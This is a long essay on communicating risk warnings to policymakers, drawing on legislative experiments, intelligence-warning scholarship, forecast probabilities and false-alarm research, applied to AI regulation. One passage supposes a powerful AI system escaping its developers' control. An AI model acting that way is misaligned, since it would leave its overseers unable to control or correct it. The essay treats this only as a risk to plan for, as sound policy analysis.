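Advocates sometimes hear that staff like stories and legislators like data. The claim goes back to Brownson, Dodson and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers*. In 2009 they gave 291 legislators, legislative staff and executive officials in six states one of four briefs on breast cancer screening. Each brief focused on either data or a story and included either state or local figures. All three groups found the briefs clear and credible, with average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5. Staff found the story with state figures most useful, while legislators preferred the data brief with state figures.

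The difference between staff and legislators may come from their jobs. An aide who drafts a speech or prepares a hearing needs an example that people will remember, while a legislator has to defend a position in public and wants numbers to support it. This explanation is a guess, and the finding itself is fragile, because the 291 participants were spread over three jobs and four briefs, which left about 24 people on average in each combination. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a review of the field, repeats the contrast between staff and legislators, but also cites two studies in which testimony or description did as well as data.

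In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) ran another experiment, this time with 331 local elected officials. Their briefs argued that zoning rules could help reduce obesity. One version was conventional, one told the story of people living in differently zoned areas, one used comparisons and graphics to make the risks easier to grasp, and one combined the story with the graphics. Officials rated no version significantly higher than the others, and 42% said they were likely to use the brief they saw.

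Local relevance mattered more to these officials than format. About 92% said data about their own area was important in choosing what to work on, and their odds of expecting to use the brief were about seven times those of the other officials. That estimate is very imprecise (the plausible range is about 2 to 53), and people who value data may simply like briefs. Still, both Brownson's and Dodson's results support giving legislators figures for their own state or district, whatever the brief's style. Dodson and colleagues also cite a survey in which policymakers said they read in detail only 27% of what they receive and never get to another 35%.

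There is little other evidence. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a systematic review, screened more than 10,000 references and found only six randomised trials. Staff and members may not differ much in whether evidence changes their minds, which is the more important question, since the effects on policy preferences stayed about the same when Lee removed legislative staff from his sample.

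### After AI became partisan

The Schiffs sent their emails when few legislators had a party line on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) followed up the email campaign that same winter with a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states. Only about 2% of those invited replied, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. Of the respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Among Democrats, 76% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, as did 70% of Republicans.

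Democrats and Republicans disagreed once the questions became specific. Formal government regulation was favored by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. Some 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%.

The same thing happened with an actual bill in Idaho in 2019, which covered software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the bias was theoretical or did not exist. The Republican sponsor then changed the argument to transparency, since outsiders could not see how the software weighed each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously. Some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested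 after a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, told the committee about a real case, a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. The bill also had the support of bail insurers, who helped to draft it because the software threatened their business.

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Both parties supported it, but a small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 proposal to make some employers also report the race of applicants and hires. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. The state's 2022 bill on facial recognition was stricter but won some Republican votes. Six academics had testified for that bill, while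 none had appeared at the insurance hearings.

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that "lack of specificity may be a strategy" for getting a first regulation started, though a vague problem can make the resulting law harder to put into practice. All their cases became law, so they cannot say how often vagueness fails. The details that divided legislators were about who suffers and what companies must do. An explanation of how a cloned voice gets past a bank's security check involves neither issue, and it might not divide the parties at all. Someone warning about AI probably risks more by tying it to an old political dispute than by explaining how it works.

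Jacobson and colleagues argue that since 2022 AI has become tied to issues on which each party already has a position, lobbying has become better coordinated, and early agreement on light rules has turned into disputes over stricter ones. These changes make it doubtful that the Schiffs would get the same result today. Offices in states without AI laws were the most responsive in 2021, and that advantage of novelty must be largely gone.

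Stories and facts may still be equally effective, at least at getting legislators to click a link. Legislators were already divided over police use of AI when the Schiffs emailed them about a wrongful arrest, yet the emails about ethics engaged both parties. But opening a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything, so Zelizer's study on veterans and Lee's on rent control are better guides to support for a bill. Based on those studies, more information will probably help sympathetic legislators to act and move their opponents a little.

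Who delivers the information may then matter more than it did before. In the 2021-22 survey, Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI. Academics came closest to being a shared choice, since legislators of both parties ranked them second on average, out of seven groups, for advice on AI's ethical and social effects.

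## Strategic and tactical warning in intelligence work

Researchers can measure how a legislator responds to an email or a short briefing, but they can't create a catastrophe to test which warnings officials would act on. Scholars of intelligence study past catastrophes, usually ones that somebody had warned about. The warning-response gap is decision-makers' failure to act on warnings they receive, and these scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether more specific warnings would close it.

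Davis (2003) distinguishes tactical from strategic warning by content. For a tactical warning, analysts look for the perpetrator, target, timing and method of a particular incident. For a strategic warning, they judge, mostly by inference, that a threat is growing or changing, and they should do so early enough for officials to reconsider how well prepared they are. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), distinguishes the two by timing. She calls a warning tactical if an attack has started or is about to, and strategic if there is still time for countermeasures. Details tend to come late, so the two definitions usually agree. But a warning that is both specific and early is tactical by Davis's definition and strategic by Grabo's, and some of the disagreement about how much detail officials need comes from mixing up the definitions.

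### Signals, noise and decisions

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gave the field its best-known explanation of why warnings fail. American officials had plenty of information before Japan attacked Hawaii in December 1941, but the reports that pointed to the attack (signals) were hidden among many more that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere (noise). "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," Wohlstetter wrote. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, quotes that remark as a caution about the Commission's own hindsight. It adds that officials in late 1941 were sure an attack was coming but thought Southeast Asia the likeliest place. If Wohlstetter is right, extra detail is not much help by itself, because false leads can be detailed too.

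The political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on the officials who receive the analysis. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes his judgment that decision-makers make the crucial mistakes most often and the people who collect raw information seldom do. Betts also thought that some failures were bound to happen. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes the resulting paradox that failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always available before a major one.

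Grabo, who spent 30 years as a warning analyst, considers a warning useless if it stays inside an intelligence agency. Grabo writes that the official who receives it "not only must be warned; he must know that he has been warned." He must also trust the people warning him enough to act. Even then, he may have good reasons to hold back, since mobilising an army is expensive and can provoke the attack it was meant to deter.

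### Dahl's theory

Erik Dahl of the Naval Postgraduate School disagrees with Wohlstetter about what was missing at Pearl Harbor. He set out his theory in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) and applied it to COVID-19 in *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020).

The theory starts from the fact that strategic warnings preceded many famous disasters, so a lack of them cannot explain what went wrong. Such warnings cover many dangers at once, and officials can rarely tell from them where to act. To stop a particular attack, officials need specific, credible information about it, which intelligence officers call actionable. They also need receptivity, which Dahl defines as a willingness to listen to intelligence and act on it. According to the summary by START, a terrorism research centre, the book concludes that agencies need better collection of precise intelligence more than they need imagination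 or better analysis.

Many earlier studies examined only failures, so they cannot show whether the supposed causes of failure were also present in successes. Dahl compared the two. According to a review from Air University Press, he found that at Pearl Harbor the United States lacked tactical intelligence and its decision-makers responded poorly to the intelligence they had. Six months later, before the Battle of Midway, navy codebreakers worked out where and roughly when Japan would strike, and their admiral trusted them enough to set an ambush. Dahl also compared the September 11 attacks and the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa with a 1993 plot against New York landmarks, which the FBI stopped with the help of an informant among the plotters. In a 2011 article, he examined 176 failed or foiled plots against American targets and found that informants, public tips and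 other ordinary police methods had disrupted more of them than high-level analysis had.

The comparison has selection problems. A foiled plot usually becomes public through arrests and a trial, and prosecutors need evidence about particular people and acts. An attack that never took shape because the target was too well guarded leaves no such record. Dahl's successes therefore probably overrepresent plots stopped by specific intelligence. Police also cannot, almost by definition, arrest a plotter they have not identified, but that is little evidence of whether a broad warning prevented other attacks, for example by persuading a government to pay for guards or for the informant. Receptivity is also hard to measure, because a historian who knows that an official acted will be inclined to call that official receptive.

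A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly objects that Dahl's book mixes two kinds of recipient of warnings. Military commanders are used to moving forces on uncertain information, and Dahl does not examine whether this habit explains some of the difference between his military and terrorism cases.

### The warnings before September 11, 2001

The summer of 2001 allows a better comparison, because the same government responded very differently to threats abroad and at home. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes an unprecedented number of reports that al-Qaeda was planning something terrible. One said that something "very, very, very, very" big was about to happen. Few gave a time, place, method or target, and the more specific ones concerned places overseas.

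Officials acted on those warnings. They closed the embassy in Yemen, moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, put troops in six countries on the highest level of protection and helped launch operations involving 20 countries against al-Qaeda cells. At home they did far less. On July 5 representatives of several domestic agencies attended a briefing that dealt mainly with overseas threats, and nobody told them what to do in response. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to share with field offices and never received one.

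This contrast supports Dahl, since the response was stronger where the information was more specific. But the 9/11 Commission gives a second reason, which is that agencies working overseas had dealt with such threats before and had a "playbook", while the domestic agencies had no plan and nobody asked them to write one.

President George W. Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on August 6 with *Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US* (2001), a short article in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence digest for the president and a few senior officials. The article was the digest's 36th item that year on bin Laden or al-Qaeda, and the first about an attack inside the country.

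The brief was fairly specific about the past. It named a man convicted over a plot to attack Los Angeles airport, and described how al-Qaeda had watched two embassies years before bombing them. It was less specific about the present. It said that al-Qaeda members lived in or travelled to the United States, and that the FBI had noticed activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. A caller to an American embassy had said that bin Laden's supporters were in the country planning attacks with explosives. The brief also mentioned a 1998 report, which the CIA could not confirm, that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft to win the release of prisoners. It gave no date, no confirmed target and no names of suspects then in the country. It did not suggest that hijackers might fly an aircraft into a building,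 and it made no recommendations.

Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had found the brief historical and had been heartened to read of about 70 FBI investigations connected with bin Laden. That figure was one of the most precise details in the document, and it made the danger seem under control. No meeting followed. The next day, a version for a wider group of officials left out the hijackings, the phone call and the investigations.

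Lower-level officials had better leads. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and proposed listing the schools and contacting them. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks. In August agents in Minnesota investigated Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to handle a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him. George Tenet, the head of the CIA, received a briefing about him titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly" but saw no link to al-Qaeda. Late that month the FBI also began looking for Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the future hijackers, who had used their real names in the United States. An analyst marked the search request "routine", which allowed 30 days for a response, and it went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

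The Commission thinks that detaining the two men could have derailed the plot. The government therefore had some of the precise intelligence that Dahl's theory requires, but that intelligence didn't reach people who understood its urgency. Senior officials were alarmed but did not have the leads. Grabo had cautioned in 1987 that officials may ignore or misread a tactical warning if no strategic warning has prepared them for it.

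Officials could also have made an attack harder without knowing who would carry it out. The 9/11 Commission lists stronger cockpit doors, longer no-fly lists, searches of passengers flagged by a screening system, and new instructions for crews. To take these measures, officials needed only a mechanism description, namely that hijackers might use an airliner as a weapon. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, had described that possibility in 1999 but judged it unlikely, because hijackers who killed themselves could not bargain for the release of prisoners. The FAA later mentioned suicide hijackings to airlines, but added that "fortunately" it had no sign of any group thinking that way. Nobody had made the case that such an attack was likely enough to justify the cost of the measures.

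Davis thinks that officials received and believed the broader warning but did not take measures to match. Some observers, he reports, call this "inconvenient warning", in which officials accept that a threat is real but will not take on the political and economic burdens of preparing for it. The Commission doubts that officials fully grasped the danger. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans before that September, and even Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote of a future attack with hundreds of dead rather than thousands.

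### The warnings before COVID-19

Public warnings of a pandemic were frequent for years before 2020. Bill Gates gave one in a 2015 talk, expert commissions gave others, and officials rehearsed a flu pandemic. In January 2019 the Director of National Intelligence told the Senate that the country "will remain vulnerable to the next flu pandemic or large-scale outbreak". These warnings specified the kind of event and its scale, but not the virus, the place or the year. Dahl points out that the director's testimony also covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change, and argues that no leader could decide from such a list where to act.

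However, governments can do much of the preparation for a pandemic without knowing which virus will cause it. They could have used the general warnings to stock protective equipment, expand laboratories and watch for new diseases. They did some of this. The Cipher Brief's *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* credits a rapid vaccine programme begun in 2008 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with laying the groundwork for a COVID-19 vaccine. But in September 2019 the United States stopped funding PREDICT, a programme that searched for animal viruses capable of infecting people. Canada's automated alert network also seems to have been inactive in the months before the pandemic.

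Specific information arrived in January 2020, but with serious gaps. Chinese authorities held back reports in the first weeks, and the virus probably began to spread in the United States before the country's monitoring systems could detect it. On January 23 an intelligence briefer told President Trump that the virus "did not appear that deadly", which was wrong. Dahl wrote in Just Security in 2023 that American intelligence agencies had done little more that winter than repeat public information.

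Trump knew more by February 7, when he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus", but he played it down in public. At that point officials could have expanded testing, bought equipment and told people plainly what to expect. Dahl treats the remark as the best evidence that Trump was unreceptive, and thinks this mattered more in 2020 than Bush's attitude had in 2001. He adds that many other countries and American states were slow too, so one president cannot be the whole explanation. The former CIA officer Paul Pillar was more sympathetic to officials in general, and argues in *Former CIA Officer* (2020) that even well-informed policymakers faced "excruciating trade-offs" that no warning could have removed.

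Dahl acknowledges in a note that some experts believe there was more tactical warning of COVID-19 than of the September 11 attacks. They seem to be right, since scientists had published the virus's genome by mid-January. But specific information is less useful against a pandemic than against a terrorist plot. Arresting a few people can end a plot, but once a virus is spreading in several countries, a government can usually only slow it, and how well it does so depends on what it built beforehand.

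### Why strategic warning still matters

The main case against relying on tactical warning, made by Grabo, is that a warning of imminent danger leaves policymakers almost no time to plan a response. Grabo concludes that warning must be strategic to help them. Davis compares the government to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can install lights, better locks and an alarm. He cites scholars who argue that a prepared government taken by surprise will limit the damage better than an unprepared one that is warned.

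On this view, warning is meant to limit damage, not to predict events correctly. Davis would therefore choose which threats to study by how much harm they could do, even if others are more likely. Like Dahl, he recognises that governments cannot prepare for everything. Before 2001, policymakers complained that routine warning reports were issued without regard for the "wrenching shift in defensive resources" that acting on them would require, and one senior official resented warnings that seemed to be written only to fill a weekly quota. Davis wants policymakers to help choose the threats and the signs to watch for, so that a later warning will partly reflect their own reasoning. He also wants analysts to set out the costs and benefits of possible responses, which would supply the efficacy information that Witte found missing from many risk messages.

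In a National Intelligence University monograph, Proctor (2024) classifies warnings by the decisions they inform. Exploratory warning informs strategy and spending, transition warning informs preventive action against a known threat, and dynamic warning informs decisions during a crisis. A fourth function, explicit warning, is communicating persuasively with people who have the authority to act.

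Much of the dispute between Dahl and his opponents disappears if the detail a warning needs depends on the decision. Police making an arrest need a name, and an admiral moving a fleet needs to know which port is threatened and in which week. A government requiring stronger cockpit doors needs to know how an attack might work and have some reason to think it likely. Legislators mostly make decisions of this last kind. Their laws and budgets take months or years to have an effect, so a tactical warning will often come too late for them to use, except as proof that the general danger is real.

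### Ukraine and the problem of belief

In *Warning about War* (2020), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. They think other scholars are too quick to blame officials for a lack of receptivity or political will. Whether a warning succeeds also depends on the nature of the conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person who gives the warning and the person who receives it. Governments get warnings from diplomats, journalists and aid organisations as well as from spies, and an official may believe a claim from one source that he would dismiss from another.

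The warnings about Ukraine in 2021 and 2022 are a good test because they were both early and specific. American officials began sharing their conclusions with allies in the autumn of 2021. In December, The Washington Post reported, citing officials and an intelligence document, that Russia was planning an offensive for early 2022 with as many as 175,000 troops. The United States and Britain later published more, including an alleged Russian plan to fake a pretext for war. Months before the invasion on February 24, the warnings had specified the attacker, the target, the approximate size of the force and the season.

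Several governments still did not expect a full invasion. In March 2022 General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde that the Americans had been right. French intelligence had thought that Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine and had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine had complained in January that foreign warnings were causing panic, and he later said that announcing the danger earlier would have cost his country $7 billion a month.

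More detail about the troops would probably not have settled the matter, because the French accepted that the troops were there but disagreed about what Russia meant to do with them. Russia also gave doubters another explanation by disguising its preparations as training exercises (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*). The Americans kept some of their sources secret even from allies, who therefore had to take parts of the case on trust. Many of them remembered that American intelligence had concluded in 2002 that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and that American forces found no evidence of those programmes after invading.

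The warnings partly succeeded. Britain believed them and sent anti-tank weapons to Ukraine in January 2022. They also gave Western governments time to prepare sanctions, but they did not deter Russia. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings fall on a spectrum between complete success and complete failure, and the Ukrainian case fits that view. The case also shows that a source can be right about a threat and wrong about its consequences, since most outside observers underestimated how well Ukraine would resist.

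### When there is no enemy plan to discover

Most of this work assumes that somebody is planning an attack. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes the scholar Thomas Mahnken's chain of warning, which begins with an enemy action that an intelligence service either detects or misses. Some AI dangers fit this model. If a criminal group is cloning the voices of a bank's customers, the police and the bank can use a report on who is doing it and how, much as Dahl's theory would predict.

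A powerful AI system can cause harm through an accident, or by escaping its developers' control, without any human conspirators. Langan Riekhof and Lin expect that technological surprises more generally can also happen without anyone intending them. Disease surveillance is therefore a closer comparison than spying. A pandemic has no perpetrator either, but laboratories can detect an outbreak if they test for it. For AI, the nearest equivalents to tactical intelligence are test results and records of how systems behave in use. AI companies hold much of this information, so the evidence-seeking regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend may have to start from a strategic warning.

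Even public information may not reach the policymakers who need it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model, R1, that shocked American policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were less surprised, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, because Chinese progress was visible in papers, patents and commercial activity. They blame a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers. They are judging a single case after the fact, so Wohlstetter's point about how clear signals look in hindsight applies. Still, regular contact would take little effort, and it resembles what Davis and Dahl recommend for spies and policymakers.

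The 9/11 Commission describes a warning method that could carry over to AI better than any theory of enemy intentions. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies learned to imagine how a surprise attack might happen, list the signs that would precede it, collect information on those signs, and build defences against the worst possibilities. Nobody applied this method to hijacked aircraft before 2001. Flight training by suspected terrorists was not on any list of signs, so Moussaoui's arrest changed nothing. Officials and AI researchers could agree in advance which test results would be alarming and what the government would do about each. They would need a mechanism description to write such a list, but no operational detail.

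The list would work only if the tests could detect the danger, and an unprecedented failure might show none of the listed signs. Even officials who accept a test result showing that an AI system can do something harmful may disagree about whether the system, or anyone using it, will do it, much as Western governments disagreed over Ukraine.

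## Probabilities, dates and false alarms

Officials and researchers who agree on a list of alarming test results still have to decide how likely a harm must be to justify spending money. Weather forecasters make this kind of decision with a simple rule called the cost-loss rule. It also shows when more detail should change a rational official's decision.

### When detail changes the decision

Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of a measure that would prevent it. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of *p* × *L*, while taking the measure costs *C* whether or not the harm would have occurred. Acting is therefore worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

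Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10, answering his cry costs them $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, staying at home could cost them $600. So the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms could then be false.

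Suppose a measure costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, so the threshold is 0.5%. An official hears that there is a 2% chance of such a loss, which could happen by any of ten equally likely routes. Each route then has a probability of only 0.2%.

| Where the 2% lies | What the measure blocks | Expected saving | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across ten routes | One route | $20 million | No |
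| All on one route | That route | $200 million | Yes |
| Evenly across ten routes | All ten routes | $200 million | Yes |

With the vague warning, no single-route measure is worth its price, and buying all ten would cost $500 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. If the warning describes a mechanism that places the whole 2% on one route, the measure against that route is justified. Partial detail can also be enough. If the warning rules out seven routes, each of the other three has a probability of about 0.67%, and all three measures become worthwhile.

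The last row is the exception because its measure works against every route. An official who believes the 2% figure therefore needs only a general statement of the risk, with no detail about routes. A power to shut down AI systems in an emergency might be such a measure. But broad measures often cost more and draw more opposition, and the measure in the last row would also fail the test if it cost $300 million.

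Detail about the remedy matters as much as detail about the danger. If the $50 million measure would work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 1%. The official may also be able to wait for better information. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, by Jewson, Scher and Messori, adds this option to the model. Waiting is less attractive for a law that will take two years to have any effect.

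The rule applies to a government that cares only about its average loss. A government that could not recover from the worst case has reason to act below the threshold. Legislators may fail to act even above it, because fighting an industry hurts them politically, while the loss they would prevent is spread across everyone.

### Words and numbers

An official needs a probability to use the rule, but intelligence agencies have usually supplied a phrase. In March 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior officials responsible for the estimate, thought the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a State Department official was startled to hear this, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues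 who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. Analysts would use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the percentages gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

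In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President John F. Kennedy that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Chiefs meant about 30%, but Kennedy thought they meant that the odds were favourable. Better vocabularies for probability do help. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood evidence-based vocabularies better than the ones that American and British intelligence agencies use.

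The threshold determines whether the ambiguity matters. An official considering the $50 million measure can read "serious possibility" as 20% or as 80%, and both are far above the 0.5% threshold. For a measure that costs half as much as the loss it would prevent, the same two readings lead to opposite decisions. "Possible" is of little use even for a cheap measure, because it also covers probabilities below 0.5%.

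Agencies have often avoided numerical probabilities because they feared officials would think the estimates more scientific than they were. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this concern in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, with 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read fictional proposals, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some, chosen at random, read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, and others read that there was a 65% chance. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting, each on a seven-point scale.

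Stating probabilities as numbers instead of words did not raise average support for action in any of the three groups. Among 208 officials at the National War College, who read three proposals, overall support was 0.10 points lower with numbers, which was not a significant difference. Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only the hostage story. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among the online participants, support for action was 0.45 points lower with numbers.

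It is unclear how this caution would affect decisions about AI. Every proposal in the experiment was a security operation with obvious risks, whereas an official considering an AI law may see either passing it or going without it as the risky choice. The greater willingness to gather information is more encouraging for the evidence-seeking rules that Casper and colleagues propose.

Numbers caused more problems when people had to produce them. In the second experiment, participants estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had errors about 14% larger than those who chose from seven phrases, because they gave too many answers close to 0 or 100. Other ways of scoring the phrases reduced the gap to between 6% and 11%, and the gap was not significant among the more accurate half of the officials.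 Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

Numbers also let an official see how far advisers disagree. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Barack Obama ordered the raid anyway and later called it "a 55-45 situation". If they had all written "a fair chance", Obama might not have known that they disagreed.

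### What a date costs when it passes

With a date, an official can judge whether a measure can be ready in time and whether it should come before other business. But a dated warning can also be wrong about timing. American forecasters count a tornado warning as false if no tornado comes within the stated area and period, even if one comes outside them (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*).

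When a predicted disaster doesn't happen by the date given, how much trust the adviser should lose depends on the probability attached to the prediction. Suppose an adviser gives an 80% chance of a disaster by the end of next year, and an official thinks it equally likely that this figure is right or that the true chance is only 10%. If no disaster happens by then, the official should lower the probability that the adviser was right from 50% to about 18%. If the adviser had said 20%, it would fall only to about 47%. An honest forecaster who gives a modest probability therefore loses little trust when the date passes, provided that people remember the probability along with the date.

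Jacob Coxon's sentence about AI that "could kill us all by the end of the decade" gives no probability, so it would not strictly be refuted if 2029 ended without a catastrophe, but opponents of regulation would certainly say it had been. In July 2023, senators heard a forecast of danger in "two to three years", and the three years ended in July 2026. Anyone who names a single year for a danger that develops gradually risks being called wrong when that year passes, even if the danger arrives a year later.

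It is safer to give probabilities for several dates, or to tie the warning to a test result agreed in advance. But a test result doesn't give a legislature a deadline, and the measure may need to be in place before the result is known.

### How far false alarms damage trust

If people stop responding after false alarms, as the villagers do in the fable, a forecaster who warns at every probability above *C*/*L* may end up protecting nobody. Roulston and Smith calculated the best warning threshold under the simple assumption that the share of people who obey equals the threshold probability. For a very cheap precaution, the best threshold rises from almost zero to about 58%. They note that the British weather service was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather. The result depends on how strongly people react to false alarms, and the evidence on this is mixed.

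About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so if false alarms do serious harm, it should show up in tornado casualties. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) estimated that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that false alarms do harm, but casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings.

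Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done in recent severe weather. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, yet respondents were largely unaware of the false alarms. About 65% rated their local frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result, and most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and other hazards had found no such effect.

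Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and did not find it either. A county's actual proportion of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. These findings rely on self-reported behaviour, and it isn't clear why the two surveys disagree.

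Laboratory experiments support a moderate effect of false alarms on compliance. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants for whom 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms followed the advice less often than a group that received nine fewer false alarms. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions.

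Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, separated advice from probabilities more directly. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss, some saw only a recommendation, and others saw both or neither. Recommendations worked better when the best choice was the one players would have made without a forecast, but probabilities were better at getting them to choose differently, partly because false alarms damaged the recommendations more. A forecast with both kept most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the recommendations were calculated was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

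Most warnings about AI ask officials to do something they would not otherwise do, so the experiment favours giving them a probability along with the recommendation. Explaining the reasons for a warning may also limit the damage if it proves to be a false alarm. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) summarises research showing that false alarms generally do not reduce people's response if they understand the basis for the warning. However, UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings become less effective over time for hazards with many false alarms.

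The cry wolf effect therefore seems to be real in some conditions but much weaker than the fable suggests. It could be stronger in politics, where a company that opposes a bill has good reason to remind legislators of a failed prediction. The weather service does not announce its false alarms, which may be why people underestimate them. Failing to warn also carries a risk. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked lower trust in the weather service to missed tornadoes as well as to false alarms.

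### Chief executives' odds of catastrophe

Several heads of AI companies have estimated how likely AI is to go badly wrong. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has spoken of a 10% to 20% chance. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. These estimates are so high that the differences between them hardly matter when deciding on a cheap measure. An official who divided Amodei's figure by ten would still get 2.5%, five times the threshold in the example.

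But the odds of catastrophe are not enough to justify a particular law, because few laws would remove the danger altogether. The law's value depends on how far it would lower the probability. If a $50 million measure reduces the chance of a $10 billion loss from 25% to 24.8%, it saves an expected $20 million and is not worth taking. If it reduces the chance to 24%, it saves an expected $100 million and is worth taking, even though the executives' figures are the same in both cases.

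The loss from human extinction is so large that the threshold falls almost to zero. Nearly any measure with some chance of helping then meets it, including measures that contradict each other. One adviser can use the 25% to argue for a pause in development, and another can use it to argue that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones. To choose between them, an official has to know how the catastrophe would happen and what each policy would do to prevent it.

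The figures are also less precise than they look, because the event is undefined. "Really, really badly" could mean extinction, a dictatorship or mass unemployment. Kent had the opposite problem with Yugoslavia, where the event was clear but the probability was vague. Without a date or a defined outcome, nobody can score the forecast. A weather service can check whether rain fell on about a quarter of the days for which it forecast a 25% chance, but no executive has a comparable record on AI catastrophes.

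An official can still learn from such a figure, mainly that someone who profits from the technology considers it very dangerous. That may be a good reason to hold a hearing. Executives who want officials to rely on their odds could build a track record with narrower forecasts, such as the probability that a model will pass a specified test by a specified month. They could also say how much they think a proposed rule would lower the 25%.

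## General statements: the 2023 sentence on extinction risk and its later use

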